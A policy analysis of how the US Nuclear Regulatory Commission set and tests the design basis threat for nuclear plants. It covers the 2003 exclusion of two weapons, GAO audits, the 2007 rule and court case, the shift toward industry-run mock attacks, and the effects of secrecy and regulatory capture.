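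The NRC had done this openly once before. When it added the vehicle bomb in 1994, it stated that the change was not necessary for adequate protection, called it a "matter of prudence", and did a cost-benefit analysis. It could have treated the two weapons the same way in 2003. That would have taken time, and the commissioners would have had to state that plants could protect the public adequately without defending against weapons their own staff thought terrorists might plausibly use.

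### What explicit criteria would have required

In their second recommendation, the auditors urged the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for excluding a threat, including the specific factors they would consider and how they would weigh them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" in its reply. It argued that the commissioners had decades of experience, that detailed criteria could unduly restrict their judgment, and that the voting record and the memorandum explained their decisions well enough. It conceded that setting out the relevant considerations more fully might sometimes be useful.

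The Government Accountability Office responded that it was asking only for general criteria or definitions. The NRC was right that no formula could anticipate every weapon, but the auditors had proposed something less rigid. A voting record also cannot easily replace criteria when commissioners disagree about what matters. One commissioner may oppose including a weapon because it seems military, and another because nobody has studied how to defend against it. Together they can block it even though neither reason has majority support, and the staff then cannot tell what evidence would change the outcome.

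A simple break-even calculation shows what a criterion might look like. NEI's highest estimate for one weapon was $7 million per site at first and $2 million a year afterwards. Spreading the initial cost over ten years gives $2.7 million a year. Suppose that a successful attack would cause $100 billion of damage, a round figure chosen for illustration. The defence is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of that loss at the site by at least:

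$2.7 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.000027, or 2.7 in 100,000

The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Assumed loss | Break-even reduction in yearly risk per site | Equivalent across all 65 sites |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 27 in 100,000 | One disaster prevented about every 57 years |
| $100 billion | 2.7 in 100,000 | One disaster prevented about every 570 years |
| $500 billion | 0.54 in 100,000 | One disaster prevented about every 2,850 years |

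The reduction in risk depends on how likely attackers are to come with the weapon and how much difference the defence would then make. If the defence lowered the attackers' chance of success by 20 percentage points and a successful attack caused a $100 billion loss, the defence would be justified at an attack rate of 1.35 in 10,000 per site each year. Across 65 sites, that is roughly one such attack every 114 years.

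To exclude the weapon under this test, a commissioner would have to believe that such attacks are rarer than that, that the defence would help less, or that the damage would be smaller. Intelligence analysts could challenge the estimated attack rate, and engineers could challenge the other two estimates. The test would also show when a decision depended on NEI's cost estimate, and commissioners would then have a good reason to have someone check that estimate.

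The calculation has weaknesses. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a terrorist attack on a reactor with much confidence, and attackers may choose another weapon once plants have prepared for this one. The NRC could reasonably worry that the numbers would look more reliable than they are. But a commissioner who votes without the numbers is still judging the same quantities.

The larger obstacle is that the NRC cannot legally use this test to decide what adequate protection requires, because Mikva's opinion forbids it from comparing the price of a defence with the harm it prevents when making that decision. It could use the test only for threats that it had already placed beyond adequate protection. The ban may have had the perverse effect of keeping the NRC's criteria vague, because commissioners who care about cost would invite a lawsuit by saying clearly that it matters. The NRC did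 not give this as its reason for refusing, and its wish to keep its discretion may fully explain the refusal.

The commissioners could have used criteria that did not mention cost. For example, they could have excluded a weapon only if guards could not lawfully have the arms needed to resist it, or only if a named public agency had undertaken to stop it in time. The first criterion would probably not have excluded the weapon that companies could afford to defend against, because a company may presumably own lawfully any defence it can afford to buy.

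### The rule of 2007

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had sued the NRC together with San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, for changing the DBT without proper rulemaking. By its own account, the suit became moot when the NRC agreed to hold one. Congress then made a rulemaking compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 and listed twelve factors for the NRC to consider. They included:

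- the events of September 11;
- coordinated attacks by several large teams;
- help from several employees;
- suicide attacks;
- threats from water and air;
- large explosives and "other modern weaponry";
- fires of long duration.

The list covers kinds of attack, their effects and planning for emergencies. It does not mention the cost of a defence or the limits of private guards, and it gives no guidance on how to weigh the factors.

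The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held that it had to consider the factors but did not have to include them all. The final rule of March 19, 2007 added attacks by several groups through several entry points, attackers willing to kill or be killed, bombs carried by boat, and cyber attacks. It dropped the word "individual" from the passage on insiders to allow for more than one. It also changed "up to and including" automatic weapons to "including", which allows for heavier ones. The specific weapons stayed in secret guidance.

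Several commenters complained that the NRC had never explained what a private force could "reasonably be expected" to resist. The NRC answered that this wording gave it the flexibility it needed and that "detailed, prescriptive criteria would be unduly restrictive". It had told the auditors much the same a year earlier. It said it was guided by the staff's threat assessments, its own experience, and the legal limits on guards, but it did not say how much each counted or what would be enough to exclude a threat.

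The Government Accountability Office nevertheless lists its recommendation on criteria as closed and implemented because of this rule. It cites the new kinds of attack and the clarification that the 1967 regulation was aimed at attacks typical of foreign armies. The clarification meets a small part of the recommendation, but the new kinds of attack are irrelevant to it, since the auditors had asked how commissioners decide what to exclude. Hall noted in 2009 that the NRC had intentionally not stated a standard, to preserve its flexibility. The closed status is therefore misleading, because the NRC did not do what the auditors had asked.

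The NRC denied that it had defined the DBT by economic considerations. It also did not carry out the cost-benefit analysis that a backfit would normally need, because the rule set the level of adequate protection. But it added that decisions about carrying out the rule, as described in the secret guidance, might take account of "the relative costs of various methods of implementing particular requirements". This is harmless if it means only that a plant may choose the cheaper of two equally good barriers. However, the same guidance lists the attackers' weapons. If the NRC also considered cost when deciding which weapons to list, it was defining the threat partly by cost, and the public could not find this out by reading the rule.

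### The court challenge

Public Citizen and its allies challenged the 2007 rule in court. They argued that the NRC had not adequately explained how it decided what guards could reasonably resist, and that the standard unlawfully limited the public's protection because of cost. Their main example was the NRC's refusal to include air attacks.

Hall rejected both arguments. Writing for the court, she found the private-force standard implicit in the NRC's decisions since 1977, although the agency had never set it out in one place. She held that the claim about cost had "no basis in the record", because the NRC had consistently denied considering cost and had justified the standard on grounds of practicality, feasibility and the division of work with the government. The challengers had argued that only cost could explain a limit on the size of a guard force. Hall answered that housing a private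 "standing army" at a plant might raise practical problems.

The court held that the standard is lawful, but its ruling reveals little about the 2003 votes. Cost is least needed to explain the decision on air attack, because private guards are not allowed to have anti-aircraft missiles. The court did not discuss the two weapons or the commissioner who thought one of the defences affordable. It also gave the NRC considerable deference, as judges must when they review an agency's technical decisions, and could overturn the rule only if the agency had acted arbitrarily or broken the law.

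Hall also accepted that the DBT need only cover threats that guards can actively fight. Most public comments on the rule had asked the NRC to consider shielding reactors with steel beams and cables, or something similar. She held that once the NRC had placed air attack outside the DBT, it did not have to consider such passive defences in the same rulemaking. This is a questionable way to set a baseline for a whole plant, since a wall may stop an attack that guards cannot. The NRC answered that federal agencies would prevent most air attacks and that measures already in place at the plants would limit the damage from the rest.

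Judge Thomas agreed that the private-force standard lawfully divided responsibility between companies and the government. He dissented only on air attack, because he thought the NRC's reassuring conclusion contradicted the studies in the record, including some the agency had commissioned.

By the time of the ruling, the commissioners had already faced another request to strengthen the secret part of the DBT. In 2003 they had told the staff to keep assessing threats that the DBT left out, but had also promised the plants a period of "regulatory stability". The staff later proposed adding capabilities to the DBT, and the proposal reportedly failed on a 2-2 vote in January 2009. The NRC still had no criteria that required the two commissioners who opposed the change to agree on why it was unreasonable.

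## How industry shaped compliance guidance and mock attacks

Security at a plant can weaken even if the regulator leaves the DBT unchanged, because what the plant must do also depends on the guidance that explains what counts as compliance and on the mock attacks that test its defences. The industry has written some of the guidance and has long wanted more control over the mock attacks. In April 2026 the commissioners decided that after 2028 the NRC will stop running mock attacks at power plants and will instead watch the companies run their own.

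### Who writes the guidance

NRC orders are often written in general terms. The interim measures of February 2002, for example, called for more patrols, more guard posts and greater distances between vehicles and buildings. More patrols could mean one extra round a night or one an hour, so companies and inspectors need a further document that specifies what is required. Whoever writes that document strongly influences how much the order costs and how much protection it provides.

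Hirsch and colleagues wrote that the interim measures came out of several closed negotiating sessions between the NRC and the industry, and that NEI "actually wrote the document that defined what constituted compliance". They gave no source for either claim, and they were campaigning for stricter rules at the time. The first claim conflicts with McGaffigan's testimony that the NRC ordered the measures without industry input. Both accounts could be partly right if the NRC wrote the orders alone and then worked out their meaning with NEI before the plants' deadline of August 31, 2002. The industry would then have had its influence while companies were finding out what they had to buy to comply.

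NEI's role in the guidance on mock attacks is better documented. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that NEI had prepared guidelines for the exercises' referees and that the NRC had reviewed those guidelines. Twenty years later, the NRC's staff were waiting for NEI to submit a method for scoring how difficult an exercise may be. The staff would evaluate the method before endorsing it.

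This arrangement lets NEI collect experience from every plant, and a single set of guidelines is likely to produce more consistent results than dozens of local ones. But the arrangement also reverses the roles of 2003, when the NRC's staff wrote the first draft of the DBT and NEI had to argue for each deletion. When NEI writes the first draft, the NRC's reviewers have to notice what is missing and argue for adding it.

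### Mock attacks before September 11

The NRC has run mock attacks at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In the original programme, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, the NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios, with help from contractors who had served in the special forces. It tested each plant about once every eight years, and companies typically knew the date six months ahead.

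By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Lyman reports that at 27 of them, or 47 percent, the mock attackers simulated destroying enough equipment to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security for the tests. The old DBT assumed only three attackers from outside, so these plants failed against a small force they were supposed to be able to stop. The results do not mean that real terrorists would have succeeded half the time.

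The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998. Lyman says the results had embarrassed the industry, which pressed the agency to end the tests instead of fixing the problems. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent that August, and several colleagues endorsed it. Senior managers refused to reverse the decision until the dissenters took their concerns to the press. The NRC then restored the programme, but also began reviewing it and planning new testing rules.

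NEI and the plant owners proposed what they called self-assessment, in which the companies would run their own mock attacks and the NRC would observe. Orrik filed a second dissent, calling the plan a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman, who knew and admired Orrik, thinks the NRC would have adopted the plan if the September 11 attacks had not made weakening security politically unpopular.

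The NRC suspended the mock attacks after September 11 and restarted them in full in November 2004. Congress made them compulsory the following year. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, by the NRC's executive director for operations (King, 2026), quotes the law's main provisions. The NRC must evaluate security at least once every three years, including with force-on-force exercises that simulate the DBT as fully as practicable. It must also reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results, as far as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate".

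### Problems with the new exercises

Conflicts of interest were already a problem when the programme restarted. One contractor supplied the mock attackers and also employed the guards at about half the sites. At those sites, the contractor would look bad, and might lose business, if its guards failed. Even attackers who weren't trying to lose might have changed the result by being slightly less persistent or inventive, and an inspector could easily have missed it.

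The industry still manages the mock attackers. In a background paper attached to King's recommendations, the NRC describes two teams, one run by NEI and the other by Entergy and NextEra, which both own nuclear plants. Inspectors and advisers from the military's Special Operations Command supervise the teams and watch for conflicts of interest. In 2019 the commissioners agreed to allow more industry-run teams, and a licensee may now set up its own if NRC staff approve it.

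The congressional auditors watched three of the new inspections at two sites while preparing their 2006 report. The Government Accountability Office considered the programme much better than the old one, partly because laser equipment gave a far more reliable record of who had shot whom. It also found several ways in which guards could do better in an exercise than they would in a real attack:

- The NRC used the same schedule for night and day attacks at every inspection, and the attackers usually moved soon after the agreed period began. Guards could therefore guess roughly when to expect them. Observers from other plants could learn the routine before their own inspections.
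- During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would try to reach. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up their positions.
- The sites chose and trained the controllers, who follow each participant and judge what happens. One site used volunteers from its workforce who had no security background. The NRC later listed poor controller training among the reasons why the exercises there had no clear result.

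The NRC answered that the mock attackers did sometimes wait longer, that it had changed the procedure for safety checks, and that it had told inspectors to watch for signs of advance knowledge. These flaws seem to have come mostly from careless planning, and they are easy to fix if the people running the test want it to be hard.

The auditors also noticed that an exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so a plant with strong outer defences might never have to test its inner ones. NEI officials agreed that this was a weakness and suggested a harder test, in which the attackers would go on to challenge each layer.

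In one of the three inspections, mock attackers got inside the plant's inner fence in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards should have been credited with shooting them first. In those two exercises, some guards left posts covering a hole in the fence once they had accounted for as many attackers as the DBT specifies. The guards evidently knew the number and assumed the attack would be no larger. Real attackers might well have sent one more person, who would then have found the hole unguarded. The company added guards and cameras, raised its firing positions and demolished several buildings, and the plant passed six months later.

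That plant had a security plan and impressive-looking equipment before the inspection. Inspectors could probably have checked both on paper without learning that the guards would abandon a breach. This is the main argument for mock attacks and for having someone independent run them.

### From three exercises to one

Since 2004 the NRC has steadily reduced the number of mock attacks it runs and has relied more on exercises run by the companies.

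| Period | Mock attacks run by the NRC at each plant every three years | Company-run exercises the NRC observes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2004 | 3 | None |
| From about 2014 | 2 | 1 |
| From January 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2028 | None | 1 |

The commissioners asked for the cut from two to one in October 2018, although Lyman notes that they also told the staff that year not to abolish the programme. They approved the detailed plan in May 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A month later, King asked them to reconsider.

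### What the staff proposed and what the commissioners decided

NEI had meanwhile asked for much more. In March 2025 it proposed that companies write the scenarios for NRC-run exercises. In July it asked the NRC to stop running exercises at operating plants. It repeated that request in September, but said that if the NRC refused, it could accept the agency setting the main features of each scenario and the company filling in the details.

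The staff recommended something close to NEI's second choice. Two months later, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded a commission decision that gave NEI its first choice after a delay.

| Issue | Industry's position | Staff's recommendation, February 2026 | Commissioners' decision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the exercise | The company | The NRC | The NRC until the end of the 2026–2028 cycle, then the company |
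| Number every three years | Several commenters opposed a return to two NRC-run exercises, though some preferred two in one visit to two separate visits | Two run by the NRC in one visit | One run by the NRC and one observed, then only one observed |
| Who writes the scenario | The company | The company if it wishes, after the NRC has chosen the targets, the routes and the features of the DBT to include. The NRC must approve the result | As the staff recommended for NRC-run exercises |
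| Recording the outcome | No pass or fail | No "effective" or "ineffective" labels, and no formal finding merely because the attackers won | As the staff recommended |

All the staff's proposals for mock attacks assumed that the NRC would keep running them, so Lyman is right that the commissioners chose an option their staff had not offered. The commissioners can overrule their staff, but they did so without a staff analysis of the option they chose. They have asked for a paper by June 2028 on how the NRC will make the change, but not on whether it should.

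King had given practical reasons for running two exercises. A single exercise may end quickly, involve only a few of the guards or test only one line of attack, and if something goes wrong, the inspectors have to come back. Two exercises are also more likely to expose a weakness. If each has an even chance of exposing it, one exercise will miss it half the time, while two independent exercises will both miss it a quarter of the time.

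The second exercise would have taken little of NRC inspectors' time. The staff estimated that an inspection with two exercises would take 144 to 208 hours, and that leaving one out would save about 32 hours, or less than 11 hours a year for each plant. The commissioners also kept the separate observation visit that the staff had wanted to drop, so their version may not save any inspection time before 2029. Companies would save more from holding fewer exercises, because they have to provide a second guard force while the regular one protects the plant.

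### Limits on the test scenarios

King also told the commissioners about two changes the staff planned to make without a vote. One was to stop physically testing certain tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow openings in the security boundary. Inspectors would look for these weaknesses in other ways. Simulations of such tactics had often been unrealistic and produced unclear results, so ending them may do little harm.

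The other, more significant change is that the staff plan to use an industry-developed scoring method that limits how many features of the DBT an exercise may combine. The Department of Energy uses a similar method at its own sites, and there is a case for it, since an attack that combined every permitted weapon and tactic would be less likely than a simpler one. King conceded that the limit could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full DBT. This understates the problem, because no single exercise can test the full DBT if the limit is set below it.

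The limit also makes the number of exercises more important. Suppose a DBT had twelve features and the limit allowed six at a time. Two exercises could cover all twelve in one three-year cycle, but with one exercise per cycle, covering them would take six years. The real numbers are secret, and some combinations of features would remain untested in either case.

According to King, the limit would keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". But the commissioners had already applied that standard when they wrote the DBT, and had removed two weapons partly because of it. If the staff apply it again when they design the test, a plant may have to show only that it can defend against an attacker weaker than the one in the DBT.

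### The case for company-run exercises

One of the NRC's reasons for these changes is Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight of reactors. The staff also argued that security programmes had matured over two decades, and that the old labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. King's whole package would cut routine security inspection at each plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

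Jeremy Groom, the acting head of reactor regulation at the NRC, told Nuclear News that company involvement would make exercises more realistic because "they know their facilities better than we do". He added that the NRC would still choose the target. The commissioners approved this arrangement for the current cycle, but Safford's memo does not specify whether it will continue once the companies run the exercises. Keeping it would be an important safeguard, because a company that chose both the target and the route could avoid the parts of the plant it was least sure about.

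Companies already have some influence over NRC-run exercises. They see each scenario in advance so that they can prepare instructions for the controllers, and they have about two weeks to object to anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the DBT. Companies know their plants best, and a conscientious security manager could design a harder test than a visiting inspector, but the company has to pay to fix any weakness the test reveals.

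The staff modelled the companies' new role partly on emergency drills, for which licensees already write the scenarios. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an attacker, unlike an equipment failure or a storm, searches for the weakest part of a plant. A scenario that avoids that part is therefore much more misleading in a security exercise than in an emergency drill.

The NRC background paper supports only part of the argument from maturity. It reports that the exercises reveal fewer weaknesses than they used to, but still reveal some that inspectors could not readily find in security plans or other documents. Inspection teams still see plants fail after several rounds of testing.

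### Recent failure rates

Few sites now fail their mock attacks. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025. Two (6 percent) were ineffective, meaning that the site did not carry out its protective strategy effectively. Another was marginal, because the guards saved only part of the vital equipment. From 2018 to 2025, between zero and two exercises a year were ineffective, for a total of eight.

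Lyman's estimate that 5 to 10 percent of plants fail each year roughly agrees with the other source. It looks higher because he is counting plants, and a plant normally had two exercises. The NRC inspected 17 power plants in this way in 2025. At that rate, an average of one failure a year would be about 6 percent of the plants tested, assuming no plant failed twice.

The failure rate has fallen very far from 47 percent, and Lyman accepts that security has improved significantly. Some of the drop may come from changes in how the NRC runs and judges the tests, but the DBT has also become tougher, which should have made the tests harder to pass. The industry can fairly argue that a programme designed for plants that failed nearly half the time need not continue unchanged. The low failure rate is weaker evidence for ending independent tests, because the plants achieved it while preparing for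 them.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw "significant declines or adverse trends". Such changes will be difficult to detect promptly with so few failures, and running half as many exercises makes it harder. If failures occur at random and average one a year, about 26 percent of years will have two or more without any change in security. A bad year could easily be chance, and a real decline could take several years to show.

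The change in labels also removes the simplest measure of a decline, the number of failed exercises. King acknowledged that the NRC would no longer formally decide whether an exercise had been effective, so it would have to revise its annual report to Congress. Inspectors will still record weaknesses and check that companies correct them, but a list of weaknesses is harder to compare from year to year, especially if companies write the scenarios.

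### Whether observation satisfies the law

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) gives the main public objection to the decision. In it, Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, calls the future exercises a "stage-managed event" and compares them to professional wrestling. He argues that letting plant managers run the tests creates an unacceptable conflict of interest and violates Congress's mandate.

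The comparison with wrestling holds only if companies fix the results, which nobody can know yet. The legal argument is stronger but might not succeed. Congress required the commission to "conduct" security evaluations that include exercises, and the NRC could argue that it conducts an evaluation when its inspectors observe and assess an exercise run by someone else. The law also lets the commission decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's package, but under that package the NRC would still run the exercises.

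The NRC background paper, written by the agency's own staff, lists three main protections against conflicts of interest: an independent team of attackers, standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios that the NRC develops with little involvement from the company. It also notes that exercises run by licensees use none of the three. The commissioners are moving to this kind of test even though it currently lacks the protections their staff rely on to satisfy the law.

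The transition plan could restore some of them. For example, the NRC could require attackers from another company's team or go on choosing the targets. The equipment will be harder to replace, because the staff found earlier that the companies' own laser gear varied too much in safety and capability for NRC-run exercises. NEI said at the time that it preferred to keep using the NRC's equipment. Under Safford's memo, the staff must look for unintended consequences of giving up both the equipment and the NRC's arrangements for mock attackers, so the commissioners are at least aware of the problem.

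### Changes to the definition of sabotage and the security office

Lyman reports two further changes that could affect the tests. The first is in the security rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026. He writes that the rule would redefine radiological sabotage to exclude an attack that caused a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as long as projected radiation doses to the public stayed within acceptable limits.

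This would be a large change for the mock attacks. At present, the guards fail if the attackers simulate destroying a set of equipment whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. Under the definition Lyman describes, a plant could meet the standard even if its core were destroyed. A test based on doses makes some sense because radiation is what harms the public, and it could suit new reactors that would release very little. For existing plants, the result would depend on calculations of how much radiation the remaining barriers would contain, and attackers who had already reached the core's safety equipment might also be able to damage some of those barriers.

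Lyman also writes that the NRC is eliminating the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. The office was still named on the cover of the NRC's report to Congress on inspections in 2025, which the agency wrote after the April decision, so any closure must have come later. If the office closes, the NRC will have to move the threat assessment staff and the branch that evaluates the industry's comments, and decide whether to keep them separate.

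## What secrecy changed

The industry lobbied over mock attacks largely in public. The NRC's own papers show what NEI asked for in 2025, what the staff recommended and what the commissioners decided, and NEI still got its first choice. Secrecy therefore cannot be the only source of the industry's influence. But in 2003, NEI commented on a draft that its critics were not allowed to read. Secrecy kept them from answering NEI's arguments before the vote and made the decision very hard for outsiders to check afterwards.

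### Who could see what

The table shows who had access to the main records of the 2003 decision and to the results of the later mock attacks. "No sign" means that public accounts mention no access, although some people may have had it.

| Group | January 2003 draft | NEI's comments | Staff's April 2003 paper | Votes and reasons | Mock attack results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensees and NEI | Yes | Yes | No sign | No sign, but licensees received the final DBT | Each licensee saw its own, and observers from other plants watched some exercises |
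| Other federal agencies and affected states | Yes | No sign | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Congress and GAO | GAO, during its audit | GAO, during its audit | GAO, during its audit | GAO read the individual votes | GAO watched three inspections and read nine reports |
| Watchdog groups | No | GAO's public summary, 2006 | GAO's public summary, 2006 | The same summary, though one group already had a vote count | General summaries |
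| General public | No | GAO's public summary, 2006 | GAO's public summary, 2006 | GAO's public summary, 2006 | General summaries |

Even GAO's auditors did not see everything at first. The NRC blacked out passages in several documents because they contained other agencies' classified information. The auditors chose the passages they wanted to see, and the NRC asked those agencies for permission to release them. GAO reported that every agency but one agreed. Its public report does not name the agency that refused or describe what it withheld, so outsiders cannot tell whether the missing material mattered.

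The auditors interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted; the fourth had left the commission. They interviewed the three together, in a session exempt from the federal open-meetings law on the understanding that the commissioners would discuss past decisions and not future policy. The auditors therefore did not ask whether the DBT might change again. A group interview is a poor way to find out why individuals voted as they did, since each hears what the others say. But the auditors also had each commissioner's written comments from 2003, which are probably better evidence than their memories two or three years later.

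GAO also consulted the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, but could not discuss the DBT's details with it because they were safeguards information. In February 2006, six weeks before the public audit, POGO wrote to Diaz that the commissioners had voted 3–1 to leave out rocket-propelled grenades and .50-calibre rifles with armour-piercing rounds. Brian repeated this to Congress in April. The vote count is consistent with the audit, which describes one commissioner who wanted both weapons in the DBT. POGO may have been right about the weapons too, but the NRC could not confirm or correct the claim without revealing part of the DBT.

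Secrecy also hurts the NRC when its critics are wrong. The auditors noted that it had made it hard for the agency to ease public concern about security. Brian, for example, told Congress that the Energy Department made its sites prepare for three times as many attackers as the NRC did. The department has a stricter DBT for sites that store nuclear weapons than for sites where the main danger is sabotage, and she did not say which she meant. The comparison is much more damaging to the NRC if she meant the DBT for sabotage, but nobody without access to the figures could tell.

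Watchdogs had also lost access to meetings between the NRC and the industry. Hirsch and colleagues wrote in spring 2003 that the public had been able to observe these meetings before September 11, but was no longer welcome even when safeguards information was not on the agenda. They said the NRC had put all the meetings under a new category, "sensitive unclassified homeland security information", which they considered sweeping and poorly defined. They did not say how many meetings the NRC had closed. If their account is right, the new category hid much more than the details of the DBT, including policy arguments that would have been of little use to an attacker.

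### What open lobbying looks like

For comparison, the public could still attend meetings when NEI and the plant owners promoted their earlier plan for the industry to run its own mock attacks. Hirsch and colleagues credited public observation with helping to slow the plan. Yet Lyman, one of the three authors, later wrote that the NRC would have adopted it if the September 11 attacks had not happened. Both claims could be true if public observation delayed the plan but was not enough to stop it.

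The decision of April 2026 also suggests that publicity offers limited protection. Lyman could compare the staff's recommendation with the commissioners' decision and object within months, but the commissioners had already made up their minds. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley accepts that procedural rules in administrative law generally help to discourage capture, but thinks they do so less directly than lawyers tend to assume.

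Openness in 2003 might still have improved the evidence. NEI told the staff what it would cost to defend against particular weapons, and the public record contains no competing estimate. Three years after the vote, Brian told Congress about an unclassified Energy Department film that showed a relatively inexpensive screen to protect structures from rocket-propelled grenades. If these grenades were in the draft, as POGO believed, the information would have been useful to the commissioner who wanted to know whether a private force could reasonably defend against the two weapons. It might not have changed his vote, since the screen may not work at every plant, but he could have asked the staff to check it before he voted.

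### Hiding what the agency knows

Economists have modelled how an agency can help an industry by keeping information from the people it answers to. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 1991) presents the best-known model, which involves a regulated company, an agency and Congress. The company knows whether its costs are high or low, and the agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and claim it found nothing.

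Congress cannot tell whether the agency found nothing or hid what it found. If the agency hides proof that costs are low, the company can continue to claim they are high and keep the extra profit. In return, the company may reward officials in subtler ways than a bribe, such as by offering the hope of a later job or by not criticising the agency in public. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting what it finds, or by changing the rules so that the company gains less from concealment.

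In the model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed, because the agency can help a group only by hiding information. Nuclear companies benefit if Congress does not know that the NRC's analysts considered a weapon omitted from the design basis threat plausible, while groups that want more security benefit if Congress finds out. Secrecy would therefore favour the companies even if both sides had equal access to the agency.

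A companion paper adds outsiders who can investigate. In Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, these are consumers or journalists. If they prove that the agency hid something, a court corrects the decision and the agency loses its income. The agency is tempted to make the concession when:

(1 − chance of detection) × benefit > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose the concession is worth 10 to the agency and the penalty is 40. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the expected benefit is 7 and the expected penalty is 12, so the agency does better by being honest. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected benefit is 9 and the expected penalty is 4, so the agency does better by making the concession. The agency is indifferent at 20 percent.

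In this model, secrecy makes investigation more expensive, and the agency hides information more often as the cost rises. If an investigation costs more than outsiders could expect to gain from it, nobody investigates and the agency can always hide what it knows. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) presents a more recent model with the same basic problem, in which policymakers depend on agency experts who can sometimes conceal their evidence.

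Several facts from 2003 fit this theory. Watchdogs could not lawfully see the records, and the public learned only in 2006 that the commissioners had removed two weapons that the staff had recommended including. The penalty was also small. GAO could criticise the decision but not reverse it, and there is no public sign that any official suffered for the outcome. When the penalty is close to zero, the inequality holds at almost any chance of detection, so making the records easier to inspect would have had little deterrent effect by itself.

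Other facts do not fit the model, which requires officials to gain something from the concession. The auditors reported no such gain. The staff told the commissioners plainly that terrorists might use the two weapons. The commissioners recorded their reasons in writing, and the NRC later gave those records to GAO. Officials who were trying to hide a favour would probably have left less evidence. The secrecy of 2003 made concealment easier, but that is not evidence that anyone used it to hide a favour.

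### Influence without bad faith

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how an industry can prevail without secrecy. Her main examples are pollution rules, which the Environmental Protection Agency writes through an open process. The law requires the agency to consider every comment but hardly limits the comments' length or complexity. Companies can afford to send technical comments, hold meetings and follow up for years. Public interest groups have fewer experts and less money, and some give up. As a result, the evidence and threats of legal action that officials receive come mostly from industry.

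Wagner calls this information capture. She argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist the industry, and even when the companies are not trying to manipulate them. It gets worse when time is short, because officials may be relieved to accept industry-written text if it leads to a final rule sooner.

This fits the 2003 discussion of costs quite well. The companies were the obvious source for the cost of each defence, and the staff were in a hurry. A conscientious official could have relied heavily on NEI's figures because there were no others.

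It fits the assessment of terrorists less well. The staff had their own intelligence reports, and NEI probably knew less than they did about which weapons terrorists used. The staff also kept the violent insider despite NEI's high estimate of the cost. There is also no sign that NEI overwhelmed them with documents, since its reported objections covered only three parts of the draft. State governments and other federal agencies commented too, although they may have had little reason to check what a barrier would cost.

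Another difference is that the groups Wagner describes drop out because keeping up is too great a burden, whereas the NRC's rules excluded watchdogs from the start. She does count secrecy among the burdens that keep people from taking part, so the DBT can be seen as an extreme case of the problem. But her account also implies that publishing the January draft would not have made the two sides equal, because POGO would still have had no access to the plants' engineering records and no way to survey 65 sites.

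The industry could also choose which of its own findings to publish. Hirsch and colleagues describe a study that NEI commissioned from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, on whether a plant could withstand a crash by a large airliner. NEI released a reassuring summary and withheld the full report on security grounds. Critics objected that the study assumed a containment wall four feet thick, which they said was thicker than usual, and an impact at 350 miles per hour. The airliner that hit the World Trade Center's south tower was travelling at nearly 600. These objections may not have been decisive, but the critics could make them only because NEI had published some of its assumptions. They could not challenge NEI's objections to the DBT in the same way.

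### What needed to be secret

There is a strong case for keeping parts of a DBT secret, because publishing them would tell attackers what they have to exceed. They could send one more person than the guards expected or bring a weapon the DBT omitted. Knowing the expected number could be useful, as shown by the mock attack in which guards left a hole in the fence uncovered after accounting for that many attackers. Attackers who are unsure what they face may also recruit more people than they need, which would increase the risk of detection before they strike.

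Hirsch and colleagues argued that the old standard was no secret to terrorists. The NRC had long published its general requirements in federal regulations, and other public documents filled in some of the details. This weakens the case for treating every element of the DBT as secret, but it does not show that publication was harmless. Few groups have the means to attack a nuclear plant, so the lack of a known attack that exploited the old standard is weak evidence that publishing it was safe.

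The 2006 audit is a better guide to what the NRC could safely have disclosed. GAO wrote a classified version and a public version, from which it removed safeguards information at the NRC's request. It described the two as substantially the same, except for details about the DBT and plant security. The public version still identifies the parts of the draft that NEI objected to, the changes that followed, and NEI's cost estimates for some of the defences, and it came out while the 2003 DBT was in force. The NRC could therefore probably have disclosed much the same information in 2003, including who had asked for each change.

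There was even less reason to keep the total cost secret, because a figure for all 65 sites reveals almost nothing about the defences at any one of them. NEI gave the auditors its own total for the industry's spending, and they published it.

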